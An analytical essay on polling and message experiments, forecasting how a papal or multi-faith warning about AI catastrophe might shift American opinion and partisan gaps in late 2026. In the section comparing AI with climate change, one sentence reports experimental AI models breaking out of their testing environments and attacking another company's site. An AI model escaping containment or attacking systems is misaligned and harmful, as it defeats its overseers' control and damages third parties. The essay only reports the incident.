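A shift in opinion would be easier to detect among Catholics as a whole. Pew interviewed 1,848 of them for its survey on Pope Leo, enough to detect a shift of about 6 points after weighting. In February, it also asked Americans about the pace of AI. If it repeats that question, it could compare the change among Catholics with the change among other Americans.

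## What does the record predict for statements about AI catastrophe?

Surveys large enough to detect a small effect are expensive, so it's worth predicting their results before running them. The polls that followed *Magnifica Humanitas* can't show how people would respond to a religious warning about AI catastrophe, because Leo didn't give one. The best guide is the record on other subjects, especially climate change, but AI in late 2026 differs from climate change in 2015 in ways that should matter.

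### AI in 2026 and climate change in 2015

| Condition | Climate change, mid-2015 | AI catastrophe, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Party division beforehand | Large | Small on whether the danger is real, larger on how urgent it is |
| Counter-cues | Republican candidates, columnists and radio hosts | The president, though many Republican politicians disagree with him |
| Pope's standing with Catholic Republicans (PRRI) | 90% favorable | 67% favorable |
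| Kind of claim | Factual and moral | Mostly moral on dignity, mostly factual on extinction |
| Who repeats it | Few bishops or priests | Heads of AI companies; clergy mostly discuss other harms |
| What people are asked to do | Consume less and replace fossil fuels | Support rules or a slowdown |

Critics could dispute a papal warning about extinction on the facts more easily than a statement on dignity, because the warning makes a claim about what a technology can do. They could tell Leo to leave that to the experts, as Rick Santorum told Francis. This reply is weaker than it was in 2015, because some of the people who build AI now give the same warning. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for AI companies to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him.

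Most Americans don't trust these executives or don't know who they are. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In early October, 83% were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026). A pope could add some moral credibility to the executives' warning and gain some technical credibility for his own.

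But he would be joining a crowd. With 73% already concerned about human survival in Quinnipiac's poll, at most 27% could become concerned. If half of the public heard a papal warning, and it persuaded a tenth of the unconcerned people who heard it, concern would rise by

0.27 × 0.50 × 0.10 ≈ 1.4 points

There is more room for people to become *more* concerned, since only 38% were very concerned.

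What a religious leader asks for also matters. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which people were split on whether to slow down if the United States might fall behind other countries. A pope who called for safety rules would be asking for something most people already want, but if he called for a halt, he would have to persuade them to accept the risk of falling behind China.

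### How partisan has AI risk become?

On September 14, 2026, Trump published six posts calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. According to RTL Today, he called it "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam." *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials.

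This is a stronger counter-cue than the one Leo faced in May, because Trump denied the danger itself and told Republicans that their opponents had made it up, along with climate change.

Voters also got a cue from the left in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported. If Republicans react against their opponents' endorsements, some of them would now associate a pope's call for a ban with Sanders.

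But other Republicans did not follow Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) describes a similar split during the election campaign. Trump softened in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation."

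Some of Leo's conservative critics also accept that AI is dangerous. McCarthy, in *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, agrees with the pope that AI must serve the human good and that technology companies can't be trusted to set their own limits. He objects that Leo relies on the United Nations and "a broadly liberal and internationalist agenda," when regulation will need the support of Trump's voters.

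Several polls show how far apart the parties are. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives the Politico results by presidential vote, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the AP-NORC results by party. The table also uses *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken in the two days after the "hoax" posts, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

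| View in 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*, September) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, September) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Pause AI development (Landymore, September) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
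| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March) | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

Most Trump voters think AI could destroy humanity, even though Trump has told them it won't. They differ from Harris voters more on what to do about the risk than on whether it could happen. For comparison, Catholic Democrats and Catholic Republicans were 38 points apart in June 2015 on whether human activity was changing the climate.

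The partisan gap may be growing. In YouGov's poll just after the encyclical, about 77% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans with an opinion thought AI was moving too fast. By late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%. If both polls are right, Republicans became much less worried over the summer, while Democrats' views barely changed. But the polls used different methods and wording, which probably explains some of the apparent shift.

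Navigator asked the same question repeatedly. Republicans' net view of AI (the share favorable minus the share unfavorable) rose from −1 in September to +15 in October. Trump's campaign for AI could have caused this, but views of AI improved by 10 points among the public as a whole. If Republicans were two-fifths of the sample, everyone else's net view must have risen by

(10 − 0.4 × 16) / 0.6 = 6 points

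So only about 10 of the 16 points were particular to Republicans. With about 400 Republicans in each survey, the margin of error on their change would be roughly 13 points. Their October rating was also almost the same as their +17 in December 2025. Alarming news may have pushed the rating down in September before it recovered, much as worry about climate change dipped and recovered in 2015.

Republican voters haven't fully adopted Trump's position on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of how he handled AI, and 42% weren't sure.

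Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican advantage in a *New York Times*/Siena poll, while Navigator found a 9-point Democratic lead. In Navigator's poll, 44% trusted neither party or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration. A religious leader therefore has more room to shift opinion on AI than on climate change, but so does Trump.

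### What experiments on AI messages have found

People respond to what they read about AI, at least in the short run. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a message that AI helps the environment, a message that AI harms it, or no message. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist. The table shows the effects compared with no message, on scales from −100 to 100.

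| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

The negative message was about energy use, but it also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by about 5% of the scale. Concern about one harm can apparently spread to others, so a pope who wrote only about dignity and work might slightly raise concern about catastrophe.

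The messenger's profession made almost no difference. The negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental effects by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a journalist. This suggests that the content of a warning about AI matters more than the messenger, but the test was narrow because the journalists were reporting scientists' findings and neither messenger belonged to a party or a church.

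People may care more about expertise when the question is technical. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults in 2024 whose opinions would matter in deciding whether an AI system was conscious. AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethics researchers ranked highest. If the same groups also rank highest on extinction risk, which is a different question, a pope would do better to cite experts than to rely on his own authority.

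Warnings about extinction seem to raise concern about it. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. According to a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

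This is good evidence against the common worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the argument step by step, and notes that attention to immediate harms has in some cases grown alongside discussion of extinction. But the experiments tested only what individuals think and, as the review notes, don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. News coverage could also keep a pope's comments about work from reaching most people, if the few phrases it repeats are about extinction.

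Concern may not lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the threat relates to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. Several of the researchers work for organizations that campaign on AI, and they published before the alarm of September 2026, so their advice could be out of date. Still, it fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that nearer harms concern people most.

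None of these experiments used a religious messenger or a party endorsement, so the forecasts below combine evidence about AI messages with evidence about popes and pastors speaking on other subjects.

### Is climate change a good guide?

There are good reasons to doubt that the climate record applies to AI. Americans had argued about climate change along party lines for years before Pope Francis wrote about it, while most have only recently formed views on AI. Navigator found that these views can change within a month. Many Americans also have direct experience of AI, since 56% use it every week. Evidence of trouble didn't take decades to appear, either. RTL Today describes how experimental OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked another company's site.

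Religious conservatives may also be more receptive to this message. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, cite one study in which conservatives were more distrustful of AI and another in which Polish students with strong religious beliefs were more prone to fear it, but also a third in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. A pope who warned about AI might be telling conservatives what they already suspected, whereas in 2015 Francis was asking them to worry about climate change, which they had learned to dismiss. On this view, a religious warning about AI could have a much larger effect than *Laudato Si'* did, with little polarization.

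The objection is right that AI may not divide Americans as climate change has, so we should be less confident in the forecasts for party gaps than in the others.

The argument that AI is different is less convincing about the size of the effect. Single messages had small effects that faded quickly in experiments on taxes, gun control and many other policies, as well as climate change. The bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear weapons also seems to have had only a brief effect, on a subject the public widely feared. In the one test we have on AI itself, the Annenberg panel found no rise in pessimism about AI after *Magnifica Humanitas*, which came from a popular pope at a time when AI was less partisan than it is now.

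If opinion about AI is easy to change, the change is also easy to reverse. A voter with no settled view may respond to the pope and then to Trump a day later.

### Four forecasts

In these forecasts, concern means the share of American adults who are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Each effect is the difference between that share and what it would have been without the statement. The ranges are judgments based on the evidence, and the confidence figure is the chance that the true effects would fall within all three ranges for that statement.

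| Statement | Rise in concern among people who hear it | Rise among all adults in the first week | Change in the party gap after a month, including any replies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pope on human dignity and AI | 0 to 2 points | 0 to 0.5 points | Less than 1 point either way | 80% |
| A pope on extinction or loss of control | 2 to 5 points | 0 to 2 points | Widens by 0 to 3 points | 60% |
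| Leaders of several faiths on AI catastrophe | 2 to 5 points | 0 to 0.5 points | Less than 1 point either way | 65% |
| Clergy close to the Republican party on AI catastrophe | 3 to 7 points among white evangelical Republicans | 0 to 0.5 points | Narrows by 0 to 1 point | 50% |

All four effects should be brief. At the rate of fading seen in experiments, a 2-point rise would almost disappear within two months. Some of it may last longer, so a safer forecast, with about 85% confidence, is that less than half a point would remain by then. This assumes that clergy don't keep repeating the message. The forecast would be refuted if an experiment found that half the effect of a single religious warning lasted two months.

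The forecast for a statement on dignity is the most secure, because Pope Leo has already made such a statement. People who hear another should become a little more likely to see AI as a moral issue, just as Catholics became more likely to see climate change as one after reading a message with Pope Francis's name on it. Their concern about survival should barely change, since the statement would contain no argument about it. The forecast would be wrong if a papal message on dignity raised that concern by 5 points or more in an experiment. The experiment would need about 1,240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise.

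A papal warning about extinction would get more attention, include an argument about the danger itself, and be much more likely to provoke a reply. Suppose 40% of each party hears the warning, and it raises concern by 4 points among the Democrats who hear it and 2 points among the Republicans who do. Concern then rises by 1.6 points among all Democrats and 0.8 points among all Republicans. Now suppose Trump calls the pope a dupe of the doomers, and half of Republicans hear this. If it lowers their concern by 4 points, concern falls by 2 points across the party.

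| | Democrats | Republicans | Change in gap | Average, if the parties are equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the warning | +1.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| After the reply | +1.6 | −1.2 | +2.8 | +0.2 |

The reply removes most of the average effect and more than triples the effect on the gap. Republicans' trust in Leo on AI would probably also fall by more than their concern changes, as seems to have happened with Francis and the climate.

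Ordinary polls couldn't detect changes this small, so the best test is an experiment in which some people see the warning, others see the warning and a reply from Trump, and others see neither. If the warning alone raised concern by 8 points or more, the forecast would be much too low. If Republicans who saw only the warning became less concerned than those who saw nothing, Leo's name would be causing a backlash that the forecast doesn't account for. If the reply had no effect on Republicans, there would be little reason to expect the gap to widen.

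A joint statement by Christian, Jewish, Muslim and other leaders should persuade people about as well as a papal one and divide them less, because it would be harder to treat as part of the quarrel between Leo and Trump. But few people would hear about it. The Rome Call for AI Ethics had signatories from many faiths and got far less coverage than an encyclical. If 10% of adults heard a joint statement and it raised their concern by 4 points, concern among all adults would rise by 0.4 points. The forecast would be wrong about reach if 30% of Americans had heard of such a statement a month later, and wrong about polarization if the same text divided the parties as much under several leaders' names as under Leo's.

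Clergy close to the Republican party are the hardest case to predict. They share an identity with the people who are least worried, and a warning from them should be more believable because it would be surprising. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez have already raised the problem of control in a letter to Trump. But since September, repeating their warning in public has meant contradicting the president, so fewer pastors may be willing to do it.

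Their effect on the whole public would be tiny in any case. If white evangelical Republicans are a tenth of adults, 30% of them hear the warning and their concern rises by 6 points, national concern rises by

0.10 × 0.30 × 6 ≈ 0.2 of a point

A warning about AI catastrophe would probably raise concern among white evangelical Republicans more if it came from a pastor who has supported Trump than if it came from Pope Leo or an unnamed source. That increase would affect politics more than the national average level of concern, because Republican politicians pay attention to these voters. An experiment could test the forecast by giving these voters the same warning from each of the three sources.

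### Outside the United States

Trump's replies and his quarrel with Leo should matter less in other countries. The argument about falling behind China also has less force in countries that aren't trying to lead the AI race. In mostly Catholic countries such as Italy, Poland and Brazil, a papal warning about loss of control might raise concern among all adults by 1 to 3 points in the first week and change the left-right gap by less than a point.

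This forecast deserves only about 50% confidence, because the evidence for it is thin and some of it is discouraging. Attaching Francis's name to a meat tax did not increase support for it among Italians, even though they had no figure like Trump telling them to ignore him. The pope is also more of a domestic figure in Italy than elsewhere, and Italians have their own reasons to like or dislike him. The forecast would be wrong if an experiment in one of these countries found that a papal warning divided left and right as much as it divided Americans, or had no effect on people who read it.

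The influence of the other statements should vary across countries in different ways. American pastors with ties to Trump would have almost no influence in Europe, and might make their warning less credible there. A joint statement could have relatively more influence in countries such as India or Indonesia, where few people are Catholic and a local Hindu or Muslim leader among the signatories would matter more than the pope.
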